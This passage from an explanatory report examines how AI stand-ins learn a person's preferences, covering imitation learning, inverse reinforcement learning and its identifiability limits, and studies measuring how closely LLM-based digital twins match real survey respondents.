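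Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, applied the idea to language models that repair software. A small "student" model learned from a larger "teacher". The two shared the work turn by turn, with the teacher's share shrinking over time, and the teacher labelled every turn, no matter which model took it. On a standard set of real software problems, the larger of their two students solved 29.8%, compared with 23.4% after fine-tuning on the teacher's own successful runs and 26.2% with the best rival method. They also measured how far the smaller student strayed from its teacher in situations the student had reached by itself. With ordinary fine-tuning, the gap narrowed at first and then widened as training continued, while with the DAgger method it stayed narrow. This is good evidence that the drift is real and that labels reduce it. But the teacher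 was a model that could label every turn of thousands of tasks, which Ana doesn't have time to do.

### What later theory changed

Foster and colleagues showed that cloning trained with the log-probability formula often doesn't need far more demonstrations than DAgger, even when jobs are long. For more than a decade, people had usually drawn the opposite lesson from earlier work.

The argument considers the first time the imitator departs from what Ana would do. Until then, it faces exactly the situations she would have faced. So one can measure the chance that it *ever* departs along her own path, without knowing what happens afterwards. The expected loss is at most this chance multiplied by the most that the whole job could lose. In the example above, this is 10% of 100 mistakes, or 10, so the earlier arithmetic still holds.

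The amount of data needed to shrink the 10% does change. The log-probability formula adds up over every step of a demonstration, so it fits the probability of whole sequences, and a longer demonstration contains more information. Foster and colleagues prove that the guaranteed limit on the chance of ever departing is inversely proportional to the number of complete demonstrations, whatever their length. The number needed to keep total mistakes below a fixed level then grows with T, rather than with T² as in the older analysis. They also prove that, without further assumptions, no method of asking the person can improve on this.

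The result assumes that Ana always does the same thing in the same situation, and that a single rule, or at least a single set of parameters, covers every step of the job. These conditions may not hold for Ana. For people whose choices vary, the required number of demonstrations can grow with T², even if the imitator is allowed to ask questions.

The imitator must also be able to represent Ana's policy. If it can't, errors grow with length again, and *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that no training formula that just adds up a loss for each step can prevent this. A model may fail to represent a policy because it is too small, or because the person knows things the model never sees. Suppose Ana turned down a dinner because of a phone call with the host the night before. Nothing in her mail records the call,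 so a model that reads only her mail can't represent the policy she followed.

The case for asking has also recovered somewhat. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) measures effort in single answers instead of complete demonstrations. By that measure, asking provably beats cloning as long as mistakes are easy to recover from and an answer doesn't take much more effort than a recorded step. In simulations of walking robots, asking matched or beat cloning on several tasks with half as many labels. That would suit Ana, who can easily answer ten questions but won't conduct ten whole negotiations just to teach the system.

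### Copying the mistakes

In all of this theory, success means matching the person's choices, so training rewards an imitator for reproducing Ana's lapses. If she drops her price whenever a buyer sighs, and regrets it every time, an imitator that learns the habit will score better on her past sales than one that keeps the price where it is.

The chess models are designed to copy a player's mistakes as well as their good moves. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that their personal models predicted everything from good moves to serious blunders better than the general ones did, and could identify players from their mistakes alone. Tang and colleagues describe their aim as learning a "flawed, human value function". Copying the flaws is useful for a chess coach, who needs to know what a pupil gets wrong, but someone using such a model to play for them in a tournament would want the flaws removed.

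Some of the flaws come from circumstances that the machine doesn't share. For example, people blunder more when they are short of time. Tarun Kumar S (2026), in *Otter*, gave a chess model the state of the clock as well as the moves so far, and adding the clock alone improved its predictions of human moves by more than two percentage points. To predict hurried players accurately, a model has to predict the moves they make because they are hurried. Similarly, if an imitator of Ana noticed that she gives in more easily late at night, and was accurate enough, it would do the same.

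Imitation copies some errors better than others. *Maia-2* (2024), which describes a later version of Maia, reports that worse moves are harder to predict, since people try to avoid them and the bad moves they make are more random. An imitator that always takes the most likely action should therefore leave out many of a person's random errors and keep the habitual ones. This makes it a little better than the person in some respects, but the habitual errors may be the ones she would most like a stand-in to drop. The record of her choices doesn't distinguish habits that are mistakes from habits that express something she values.

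### Copying the wrong reason

An imitator can also match a person's choices for a reason the person didn't have. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. The recordings show the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on and gives too little weight to pedestrians. It does well on new recordings because the light accompanies braking in those too. But when the network drives the car, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it can fail to brake when it should.

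A second network with the dashboard covered up drives well, although it has less information. Testing how well the networks predict recorded driving doesn't reveal this difference. De Haan and colleagues cite a driving simulation by Wang and colleagues in which one network was given the car's recent path and an otherwise identical one was not. The network with the extra information predicted the recorded driving better, with a perplexity (a measure of surprise, where lower is better) of 0.83 against 0.99. But when the two drove, it covered about half the distance the other did and had nearly twice as many collisions. An action is often similar to the one just before it, so a network that is given the last action, or can work it out, may simply repeat it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and describes it as widespread.

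The same thing could happen with Ana's invitations. When she wants to go to something, she answers warmly, asks who else is coming, and accepts a day or two later. She is warm because she has more or less decided to go. An imitator may learn instead that warm first replies lead to acceptances, and it would do very well when tested on twenty years of her real correspondence. But when it sends a polite, warm first reply to a man she can't stand, it would then read its own message and accept his invitation.

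An imitator with causal confusion fails the test of matching reasons, and here it also fails to match the person's choices once it acts for itself. Better prediction on old records is therefore weak evidence of better conduct. In the *Otter* study, adding the last 20 moves improved predictions by about five percentage points, but those predictions were about games that people had already played. Testing whether the model plays more like a person would require letting it play games itself.

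De Haan and colleagues try to separate a person's reasons from the cues that merely accompany them. They train one network that can act on any selection of the available cues, then try different selections and keep the ones that work. In two simple control tasks, this found the true causes within tens of attempts. The method needs a score, such as points in a game, to show which selections work, and Ana's social life has none. The alternative is to ask the person about cases where the selections lead to different actions. This took far fewer questions than DAgger in the simple tasks but didn't work in the video games they tried. Still, Ana could explain the warm replies in one sentence if asked.

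### What a record of choices can support

Neither cloning nor DAgger depends on whether the imitator feels anything. The training formula compares a policy's probabilities with a person's actions, so two systems with the same probabilities get the same score even if only one of them has experiences. A chess model can reproduce a nervous player's retreat without feeling nervous. The player's feelings matter because they helped produce the moves, but the model learns their effects from the record. An imitator could likewise pick up some of a person's sensitivities, such as being quick to take offence at a symbol, to the extent that they affect the recorded actions.

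Copying Ana's past choices may be nearly enough for handling her invitations. She has answered hundreds of them, she can correct the system when it goes wrong, and most errors can be repaired. Selling her piano is harder, since she has only one and can't easily get it back. Her past haggling over bicycles gives some idea of how she would bargain, but the system should check with her before it accepts an offer.

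The ventilator is different because Ana's record contains nothing like it, and by the time the decision arises, nobody can ask her. A trained policy will still produce a probability that she would refuse, as it does for any situation it can take in. But that probability will come from how other people have chosen, or from what Ana did in situations that resemble this one only on the surface. A nurse who has been on a ventilator has no such choice of Ana's to copy either. She may know from her own experience what Ana would be facing, but she still has to work out what Ana would have cared about in that situation.

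## Inferring the values behind the choices

Ana has never chosen anything from a hospital bed, so copying her choices won't settle whether she would want the ventilator. But in hospital she would presumably still care about the things she has cared about all her life. Someone who could infer her values from her past choices could then use them to predict choices she has never made.

Researchers call the backward step *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives each outcome a number, and a program learns behaviour that earns a high total. The inverse problem is to infer the reward function from the behaviour. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) compares this with behavioural cloning, using the example of an expert who demonstrates routes through a city. A cloner learns which way the expert turned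 at each junction. The inverse method looks for features that explain the routes, perhaps that they avoid hills, and can then plan a journey through streets the expert never used. Most algorithms repeatedly work out how someone with a guessed set of values would behave, then adjust the guess to bring that behaviour closer to the recorded behaviour.

A number for each outcome is not a reason Ana could give, but it comes closer if it is a sum over features such as quiet, company and money, and the algorithm estimates how much each feature matters to her. A stand-in with good estimates could decline a party because she values quiet, which would give it some chance of matching her reasons as well as her choices.

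### A formula for imperfect choosers

Ng and Russell formalized the problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) and pointed out that it has too many solutions. Even if a person always chooses optimally, many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. One of them gives every outcome the same reward, which makes any choice optimal, so Ana's record is consistent with her not caring whether the piano goes to the student or to the dump. To avoid such answers, they suggested picking the values that make the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by as much as possible. This rule excludes indifference, but only by convention, since Ana's values may not separate her options so sharply.

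Real people also choose badly some of the time. The usual remedy is to assume that they choose noisily, with better options more likely but not certain:

P(option) = exp(βU(option)) / sum of exp(βU) over all the options

Here U is how much the person values an option, and β is how closely her choices follow her values. At β = 0 she picks at random, and at a very high β she nearly always picks the option she values most. With two options, the probabilities depend only on β times the difference in U between them.

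Suppose Ana often chooses between a quiet evening and a party, and picks the quiet evening 73% of the time. The formula predicts this if β = 1 and she values the quiet evening more by 1, since e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.73. It makes the same prediction if β = 10 and she values the quiet evening more by 0.1, or if β = −1 and she values the party more by 1, because β times the difference in value (quiet evening minus party) is 1 in each case. In the last case, she tends to choose the option she likes less. An observer who watched a thousand more evenings would know the percentage more precisely, but still couldn't tell which of these descriptions is true of her.

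Ana prefers the quiet evening whether β is 1 or 10, so the difference doesn't affect how a stand-in should answer her invitations. The difference matters when the stand-in has to weigh her evenings against something else. Suppose she also takes the earlier of two trains 73% of the time. If she chooses trains and evenings with equal care, the two gaps are equal. But if she chooses trains carelessly, at β = 1, and evenings carefully, at β = 10, getting her preferred train is worth ten times as much to her as getting her preferred evening. A stand-in that could arrange only one should arrange the train.

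A negative β would reverse the advice, so an assistant that assumed one would accept every party invitation on Ana's behalf. The assumption is absurd when applied to a whole person but less absurd for a single area of life, because people do stay at home out of shyness and wish they had gone out.

Random errors can help an observer. If Ana chose the quiet evening every time, her choices would show that she prefers it, but not how strongly. If she sometimes chooses otherwise, the rate indicates the size of the gap in value between the two options. With the same β, the gap is about three times as large if she chooses the quiet evening 95% of the time as it is if she chooses it 73% of the time. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show that noisy comparisons can reveal more about values than perfectly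 consistent ones. They add that this depends heavily on the errors following exactly this formula.

### Telling values from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that not knowing β is only part of the problem. Even an observer who knew what a person would do in every possible situation would still have to split this behaviour into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and lapses. Any reward function will fit, whatever the person actually values, because it can be paired with a planner that produces the same behaviour.

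Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, does not by itself rule out absurd accounts of Ana's values. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can write it out. Any full explanation of Ana's behaviour must contain enough information to generate that behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest program that does only that. Some absurd explanations are barely longer than that program. One is that Ana values nothing and acts as she does anyway. Another is that she is perfectly rational and values only doing exactly what she does in each situation, including haggling badly when she is tired.

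A sensible explanation of a person's choices has to specify more than an absurd one, because it must include which of her acts are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the absurd explanations.

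Preferring shorter accounts also fails to rule out the reverse of the sensible one. We can reverse the correct account of Ana by putting a minus sign in front of everything she values and assuming she pursues the worst outcomes in just the way she really pursues the best. The two changes cancel, so the reversed account predicts the same behaviour, and it is hardly any longer. An assistant that adopted it would try to give her the opposite of what she wants.

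The proofs assume a programming language in which operations like reversing a sign take little code, as they do in ordinary languages. Armstrong and Mindermann argue only informally that sensible explanations are more complex than absurd ones, and they label this claim a conjecture. The reversed account is a problem even if the conjecture is false.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a game of poker to show why it is hard to infer what a person wants from what they do. Alice has a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only if he holds two particular cards, but he has been playing as though he does. She calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has the cards. Her call is consistent with both wanting to win and wanting to lose. In practice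 we would watch how Alice plays when she knows what Bob is holding, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that interpreting her play this way already relies on many assumptions about people. They call these *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which behaviour alone cannot supply.

One way to learn how people err is to study them on tasks whose goals we know. A chess player is trying to win, so her blunders show how she errs, and we might expect her to err similarly where we don't know her goals. This requires a modest assumption, that she is trying to win, and a stronger one, that her errors carry over to other tasks. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner (how a person turns values into choices)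 and the values in separate steps and met significant practical difficulties.

### Which ambiguities matter

A stand-in doesn't need to know everything about Ana's values. Skalse and colleagues treat ignorance as harmless if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same decision. For example, adding ten to the value of every outcome changes no decision. Crediting Ana with some value when a buyer makes an appointment and deducting it when the appointment is over doesn't change any either, as long as the amounts are adjusted for the delay. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the observer has the right model of how a person chooses, most kinds of data about her choices are enough to work out the best behaviour *in the same environment*.

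The guarantee fails when the environment changes. Suppose Ana once put a piano into an auction where half the instruments went to players and half to decorators, although keeping it was worth 3 to her. She might value a sale to a player at 10 and a sale to a decorator at 0, or she might value them at 4 and 6. Both average 5, so both explain why she sold. Now she has another piano, and decorators buy nine in ten at the only auction house still open. Her earlier decision doesn't show whether she should sell this one. She should keep it if she cares only about players, since selling is then worth 1 on average, but sell it if she slightly prefers decorators, since selling is then worth 5.8.

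Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the probabilities linking acts to outcomes change, the values inferred from earlier behaviour may support almost any choice. The result requires that people value the outcomes of their acts and not just the acts themselves, as Ana surely does. Watching her at several auctions with different odds would narrow the possibilities, but there is no such record of her choices about intensive care.

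All this assumes the right model of how people choose, and nobody has one. Such a model needs a discount rate, which says how much less a person cares about outcomes the later they come. If Ana keeps putting off the dentist, an observer who underestimates her discounting will conclude that she doesn't care much about her teeth. Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny error in the assumed discount rate can make the inferred values close to unrelated to the true ones, almost 0.5 apart on a scale where 0 means equivalent and 1 means opposite. The same is true of a tiny error about what a person's actions will lead to.

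These are worst cases, and an inference about Ana may go much better. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model produced large errors, but a more accurate model produced smaller ones. They conclude that people should use the method cautiously, check its results and combine it with other kinds of evidence.

### Reading other minds by one's own

People also have to infer values from choices, and they do it every day, hardly noticing. If Ana leaves a party at nine, her sister concludes that she was tired, not that she loves parties and is bad at pursuing what she loves. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Brown has small classes and also comes earlier in the alphabet, so either could explain the choice, but nobody considers the alphabet.

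Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree in such judgements, and infer that they must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. These assumptions could plausibly come from people's similarity to one another. Ana's sister mostly tries to get what she wants, so she assumes Ana does too, which rules out a negative β before she sees any evidence. If so, a stand-in may need to resemble its principal in some way, but it remains to be settled which way.

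Perhaps a system has to have feelings to infer people's values from their choices. Someone who has burned her hand knows that pain is bad, as well as that people pull away from it. When Ana snatches her hand off a stove, this observer needs no data to reject the idea that Ana likes burns but keeps failing to get them. She knows both the value and the behaviour from her own case, while an observer who has never felt anything lacks even that one example.

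Yet a zombie, a functional duplicate that feels nothing, would dismiss the idea just as quickly, because it processes the same information in the same way. If zombies are possible, then the inference depends on how an observer's reactions are organised, not on whether she feels them. If functionalists are right that zombies are impossible, the organisation is still enough, because the feeling comes with it. One could object that a zombie gets the right result without understanding why it is right, but this objection concerns the zombie's understanding, not its accuracy.

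The argument for a similar mental structure starts with how detailed the planner is. Ana, for example, gives in more easily late at night, but nobody has measured by how much. An observer with the same weakness can imagine being tired and facing the salesman, and notice what she herself would be inclined to do. This method, which philosophers call simulation, lets the observer use an entire human planner, quirks included, without having to describe it.

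People are worse at inferring values from choices than one might expect. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, used almost 10,000 problems in which people chose between gambles, such as $5 for certain or an even chance of $10. People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the rule of taking the higher average payout. But psychologists have found that people interpret other people's choices as though the choosers were rational, ignoring biases they share. Similarity can also mislead an observer who differs from the principal in the relevant respect. For example, a sister who loves parties may attribute Ana's quiet evenings to shyness.

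The remaining possibility is that learned facts about people are enough. Language models provide some evidence, since they have learned about people largely from text and have no body that gets tired. Liu and colleagues compared what models and people inferred about a person's likes from 47 observations, each showing the person choosing one set of objects over others. When GPT-4o reasoned before answering, its inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with people's.

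That figure measures agreement with human observers, not whether the model is right about the choosers. When the same model predicted which gambles people would take, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the higher-payout rule and only 0.61 with the actual choices. Its predictions of what monkeys would choose were closer to human behaviour than its predictions for people. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) find that more advanced models make more human-like choices in tasks about preferences, though they often remain rational in tasks about beliefs. Choosing like a person is different from predicting one, but the finding is a reason not to treat the older results, which came from 2024 models, as a fixed limit.

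Text can supply normative assumptions that other behaviour cannot. It records more than choices: people write that they regret a purchase, make excuses for missing a wedding, and argue about why a cousin left her husband. Writing is behaviour too, and a reader could in principle interpret every expression of regret as a boast. But a model that learns to continue human text learns to explain people as other people do, and so takes on their normative assumptions without having to derive them. Those assumptions work for Ana because she is similar to the people who wrote the text, so the model itself need not resemble her.

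So learned facts seem to be enough for the simple inferences researchers have tested. They are likely to be less reliable if Ana is unlike most people who write, or if her motives are ones people rarely put into words.

### Using words as well as choices

A stand-in that can use language can learn from a person's words as well as their behaviour. If a robot watches someone carry a cup across a desk by a roundabout route, many things could explain the route. *Masked IRL* (2025) describes a system in which a language model takes an instruction such as "Stay away from my laptop" and works out which features of the scene matter. Training then pushes the reward function to ignore the others. If the instruction is vague, the language model uses the person's demonstrations to clarify it.

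General knowledge of people can also provide a starting point before a stand-in has seen any choices. In *Agentic-Priors* (2026), Arcanjo, Li and Stein ask a language model what trade-offs a new user would make, such as how much a commuter would pay to save an hour of travel. Money gives the answers a common scale, which bare utilities lack. The system converts the answers into starting values for the noisy-choice formula and updates these after each real choice. On seven datasets about travel, cars, beer and credit cards, this method predicted people's first choices 5 to 40 percentage points more accurately than starting with no information.

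On most of the datasets, the system did almost as well when the language model had no information about the individual user, so most of the benefit came from general knowledge of how people approach such choices. The language model's estimates were also much too confident. Their ranges had to be made about 16 times as wide before the system could learn properly from them. A stand-in that began with such general, overconfident estimates of Ana would be slow to notice where she differs from other people.

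Wojtowicz and colleagues let people correct the inferred reasons. A language model listed reasons for choosing various options and condensed them into ten dimensions, such as privacy and tradition for moral dilemmas, or humour and emotional depth for films. About 900 people then made 20 choices each, either between responses to dilemmas or between films. Among those who only made choices, the ten dimensions predicted further choices better than ten random ones did, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. This supports the idea that much of the success in inferring values comes from knowing which reasons a person could plausibly have.

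Other participants saw the model's inferences in plain words after each choice. Some could strike out the wrong ones, which raised accuracy by a further 4.5 points for dilemmas but not at all for films. Others could change how strongly the model thought they liked or disliked something, which added between two and three points for both dilemmas and films. But the participants who struck out inferences about films still preferred the profile that used their corrections, and rated its predictions as more accurate. So people can endorse an account of their values that predicts their choices no better. They may simply like a description they helped to write. Or their corrections may have reflected their lasting tastes, while the study asked which film they would rather watch *right now*, which could depend on their mood that day. The results don't show which explanation is right.

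A stand-in can also choose its questions. *BED-LLM* (2025) presents a method that picks the question whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most. In a test on film tastes, it led to better-rated recommendations than simply prompting a language model to ask questions. However, language models played the user and rated the recommendations, so the test didn't show how well the method works with real people, who get bored, contradict themselves and sometimes don't know the answer.

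A system can make good recommendations without understanding the person. For example, a model could recommend the cheapest flight to someone who cares only about leaving early, and be right for as long as the cheapest flight is also the earliest. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) describes a test that measures recommendations and understanding separately. A model recommends one of three flights, sees which one the user prefers, and repeats this over several rounds. The researchers compare both its recommendations and its beliefs about what the user wants with those of an ideal reasoner.

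Questions could help most with the ventilator, provided someone asks them while Ana can answer. Suppose she says now that she would refuse it. If she dreads the pain, sedation might remove her objection. If she dreads depending on others permanently, she might accept a week on the machine but not a year. The doctors would need to know her reason, and they couldn't tell it from her refusal alone. She can explain it to the system today, although she would be describing her feelings about something she has only imagined.

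## How closely digital twins match the people they model

Researchers can check a system's predictions against what people tell them, such as whether they trust the courts, how they feel about targeted advertising, or how much of a cash prize they would give to a stranger. The system's record on these questions gives some idea of how far to trust its predictions about things nobody can check, such as what Ana would want if she were in a coma.

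### Building and testing a twin

Most digital twins are ordinary language models with a long prompt. Researchers collect information about a person, put it in the prompt, and tell the model to answer a question as that person would. Some also fine-tune the model on other participants' information and answers. Researchers test the twin on *held-out* questions, which the person has answered but whose answers the model wasn't given.

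The information can come from a conversation or a questionnaire. Twin-2K-500, a public dataset that Toubia and colleagues released in 2025, holds questionnaire answers from 2,058 Americans. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, list what each person answered: 14 questions about demographics, 279 from personality tests, 85 on cognitive abilities and 34 on economic preferences, as well as decision problems and a pricing study. The first twins built from these data were 71.7% accurate on held-out questions, according to Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*

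The 71.7% figure is hard to judge on its own because people don't always give the same answers twice. Researchers therefore measure test-retest agreement by asking the same people the same questions again some weeks later. The Twin-2K-500 twins scored about 88% of that benchmark, but a twin can reach a high percentage of it while knowing very little about the person.

### What a two-hour interview adds

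In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested digital twins of 1,052 US adults. They revised the study in November 2026 with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewed each person for about two hours about their life story and then their views on society. The participants then took the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes) and a personality test, played five economic games for real money, and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

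The researchers built several twins of each person, each from different information. To keep the test fair, they removed the target question from the twin's input and dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview. On the remaining 150 questions, a prediction counted as accurate only if it exactly matched the person's answer.

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy as a share of retest | Share of the gap closed |
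|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the commonest answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Twin with demographics only | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Twin with interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Twin with interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned twin with interview and surveys | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracies and do not appear in the paper. The twin's accuracy is about 92% of the retest score (72.8 / 79.5), but always guessing the most common answer, without knowing anything about Ana, gives 75% (59.3 / 79.5). A more informative measure is how much of the gap between that guess and the retest score the twin covers. The gap is 79.5 − 59.3 = 20.2 points, and the twin covers 72.8 − 59.3 = 13.5 of them, or about 67%, which is still a substantial gain from knowing the person.

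A digital twin could in principle predict a person's answers better than the person's own earlier answers do, so test-retest agreement isn't strictly a ceiling, although researchers often call it one. Suppose Ana would say yes to a question nine times in ten, depending on her mood. Two of her answers, given independently, agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, while a twin that always says yes for her is right 90% of the time. A score near the retest figure therefore doesn't mean there is almost nothing left to learn about her.

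The twins were almost as accurate with much less than the full interview. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. It was 68.7% when they replaced the full transcript with bullet points, which kept the facts but not the person's way of talking. Sometimes the model found an answer that the person had given in passing, and sometimes it inferred one. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. In the interviews, participants stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four more in ten.

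Predictions of personality improved too, but predictions of choices in the economic games did not. In one of these games, the dictator game, a player receives some money and decides how much of it to give away. On a scale from 0 to 1, twins with demographics missed people's choices by 0.27 on average and twins with interviews and surveys by 0.29, while guessing the average choice for everyone missed by 0.28. The participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21, so they were not very consistent, but their earlier choices still predicted their later ones better than the twins did. Fine-tuning reduced the twins' error to 0.24, but it did so by making them predict the same answer for nearly everyone.

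### Good accuracy with weak correlation

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) reached a gloomier conclusion in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited people from the Twin-2K-500 panel to take part in 19 new preregistered studies, whose plans they had published in advance. The studies covered 164 outcomes, including views on hiring algorithms, willingness to share particular news stories, and judgements of how creative an idea was. Each person's twin, built on GPT-4.1 with all of that person's earlier answers, took part in the same studies.

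This accuracy score gives credit for near misses. It is 1 minus the average miss divided by the width of the scale, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 1 − 1/6 ≈ 0.83. The twins, which were given more than 500 answers per person, averaged 0.748, about 0.01 higher than the 0.734 averaged by a model with no information about the person. Twins given only demographics averaged 0.746, which was not significantly different from the full twins' score. Random answers scored 0.629.

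The researchers also calculated a correlation for each outcome, which measures how consistently people who gave higher answers had twins that gave higher answers. It averaged 0.20 for the full twins, 0.15 with demographics and 0.08 with no personal information. A correlation of 0.20 means that the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation in people's answers.

Accuracy can be high even when correlation is weak, because most people answer most questions similarly. If four people answer 4, 5, 5 and 6 on the seven-point scale, a model that predicts 5 for everyone is off by half a point on average and has an accuracy of 0.92, even though its predictions don't capture any of the differences between them.

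Correlation can also improve while accuracy stays the same. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over things at 2 and 4. Twins with only demographic data predict 3 for both, while twins with full data predict 3 and 5. Each prediction is off by one point, but only the twins with full data put the two people in the right order. In one of the real studies, full data raised the correlation on this question from 0.11 to 0.56, while accuracy rose only from 0.89 to 0.91.

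Someone who wants to know which customers are most likely to buy a product may only need to rank them. But a stand-in for Ana has to act on her actual answer, not on her rank. If anything above 4 counts as a yes, the person who answered 4 has said no, but her twin's answer of 5 would count as a yes on her behalf.

Wang and colleagues point out that if a set of twins' answers were shuffled and assigned to the wrong people, the average and the spread would stay the same, so comparing only those would not reveal the mismatch. They reanalysed 12 of the behavioural studies in Twin-2K-500 and found that twins could reproduce the average human effect while giving little information about who departed from it.

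### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues found five patterns in the errors. One, which they call *insufficient individuation*, is that the twins are too much like one another. The twins' answers varied less than people's did for 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers of a model with no personal information (0.175 apart, on a scale from 0 to 1) than to those of the people they were modelling (0.252 apart). Part of the gap between twins and people comes from people's own inconsistency, which no twin could match. Guessing near the average is also sensible for anyone who knows little about a person, since it keeps the likely error small, but it makes Ana's twin least reliable wherever she is unusual.

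The twins' answers also tend toward stereotypes. They were closer still to those of twins that had only demographics (0.132 apart), as if the model had mostly used the 14 of its 500 answers that covered age, income, party and so on. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith 2026), part of a Pew Research Center report, found that synthetic respondents in surveys of whole populations also exaggerate the differences between demographic groups. Park's team found a related fault in twins with only demographics, whose attitudes had an average correlation of 0.57 with political ideology, compared with 0.26 in the real participants. Adding interviews and surveys lowered the twins' correlation to 0.38. If Ana is a conservative who wants more public housing, a twin like this may well get her view wrong.

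*Representation bias* means that twins fit some groups better than others. In Peng's studies, they were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, and moderate politics and religious attendance. The Pew report introduced in Smith's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) found more errors for Republicans and for Black adults. Some of the difference may reflect how consistently people answer. Park's most detailed twins were between two and three percentage points more accurate for some education and income groups than for others, but the groups differed at least as much in how often people gave the same answers when retested.

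*Ideological bias* shifts the answers in one direction. Peng's twins were more likely than their human counterparts to say that people are fair and can be trusted. They were also more willing to pay taxes for healthcare, more accepting of hiring by algorithm, and less bothered by online targeting. A stand-in with that last bias would be too lax about Ana's privacy, and random checks of its average accuracy could easily miss this.

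The remaining distortion is *hyper-rationality*, meaning that the twins knew more and reasoned better than the people they modeled. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) used a standard anchoring experiment, in which an irrelevant number sways people's guesses about how many African countries there are. One model, simulating about 2,000 different Americans, gave the correct figure of 54 in 99.95% of cases.

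Testing twins on famous experiments can hide this fault. Peng's twins showed a strong default effect (a tendency to stay with the preselected option) in a classic experiment, but not in a new one designed to test the same effect. The model's training data probably included the classic experiment, so its answers matched the published result but revealed little about how the person in the prompt would behave.

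Richer information reduces some of these faults. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) modelled people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain, a sample closer to Ana than most. Twins given only demographics drifted towards average attitudes and did too well on questions about financial knowledge, rarely making a mistake or saying "don't know". Giving each twin about 175 of the person's survey answers reduced both problems without eliminating either. Park's team measured eight distortions, some of which overlap with Peng's. Compared with demographics alone, interviews and surveys closed a median of 53.5% of the gap to the real participants, and fine-tuning closed 69.3%. Neither approach reduced hyper-rationality in the economic games.

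### Why the two studies disagree

Park's twins look like fairly good matches for the people they model and Peng's look like poor ones, partly because the studies scored them differently. One study counted only exact matches and the other gave credit for near misses, so the similar-looking scores of 72.8% and 0.748 are not comparable.

The correlations differ more. Peng and colleagues point out that an earlier version of Park's study calculated them across questions for each person, whereas they calculated theirs across people for each question. Even a twin built with no information about Ana can have a high correlation with her across questions. Nearly everyone agrees more strongly that honesty matters than that taxes are too low, so any plausible set of answers will be high and low on roughly the same questions as hers. When Zhang and Ma calculated both kinds of correlation for the same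 twins, those across questions were medium to large, but most of those across people were below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were no better than chance.

The models differ too. Claude Opus 5.5 is far newer than GPT-4.1, but newer models have not much improved twins built from Twin-2K-500. Peng's team tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among others, but got their best average correlation, 0.23, from GPT-4.1 with a setting that makes its answers less random. Zhang and Ma ran six other models on the original Twin-2K-500 questions and got accuracies from 67.8% to 72.0%, about the same as the first twins. Opus 5.5 might do better on Peng's questions, but these results give no strong reason to expect a large improvement.

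The choice of questions probably matters most, because a twin has more to go on when its data covers related topics. The General Social Survey covers broad attitudes, many of which come up in a conversation about someone's life, and Park's survey-based twins were also given the person's answers to the survey's other questions. Peng's studies covered topics that the original 500 questions had barely touched. Kinzinger and Hartmann, who also calculated correlations across people, built twins of 500 participants in a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 questions held out from that survey. Their best correlation was 0.59, almost three times Peng's, although they used open-weight models that anyone can download.

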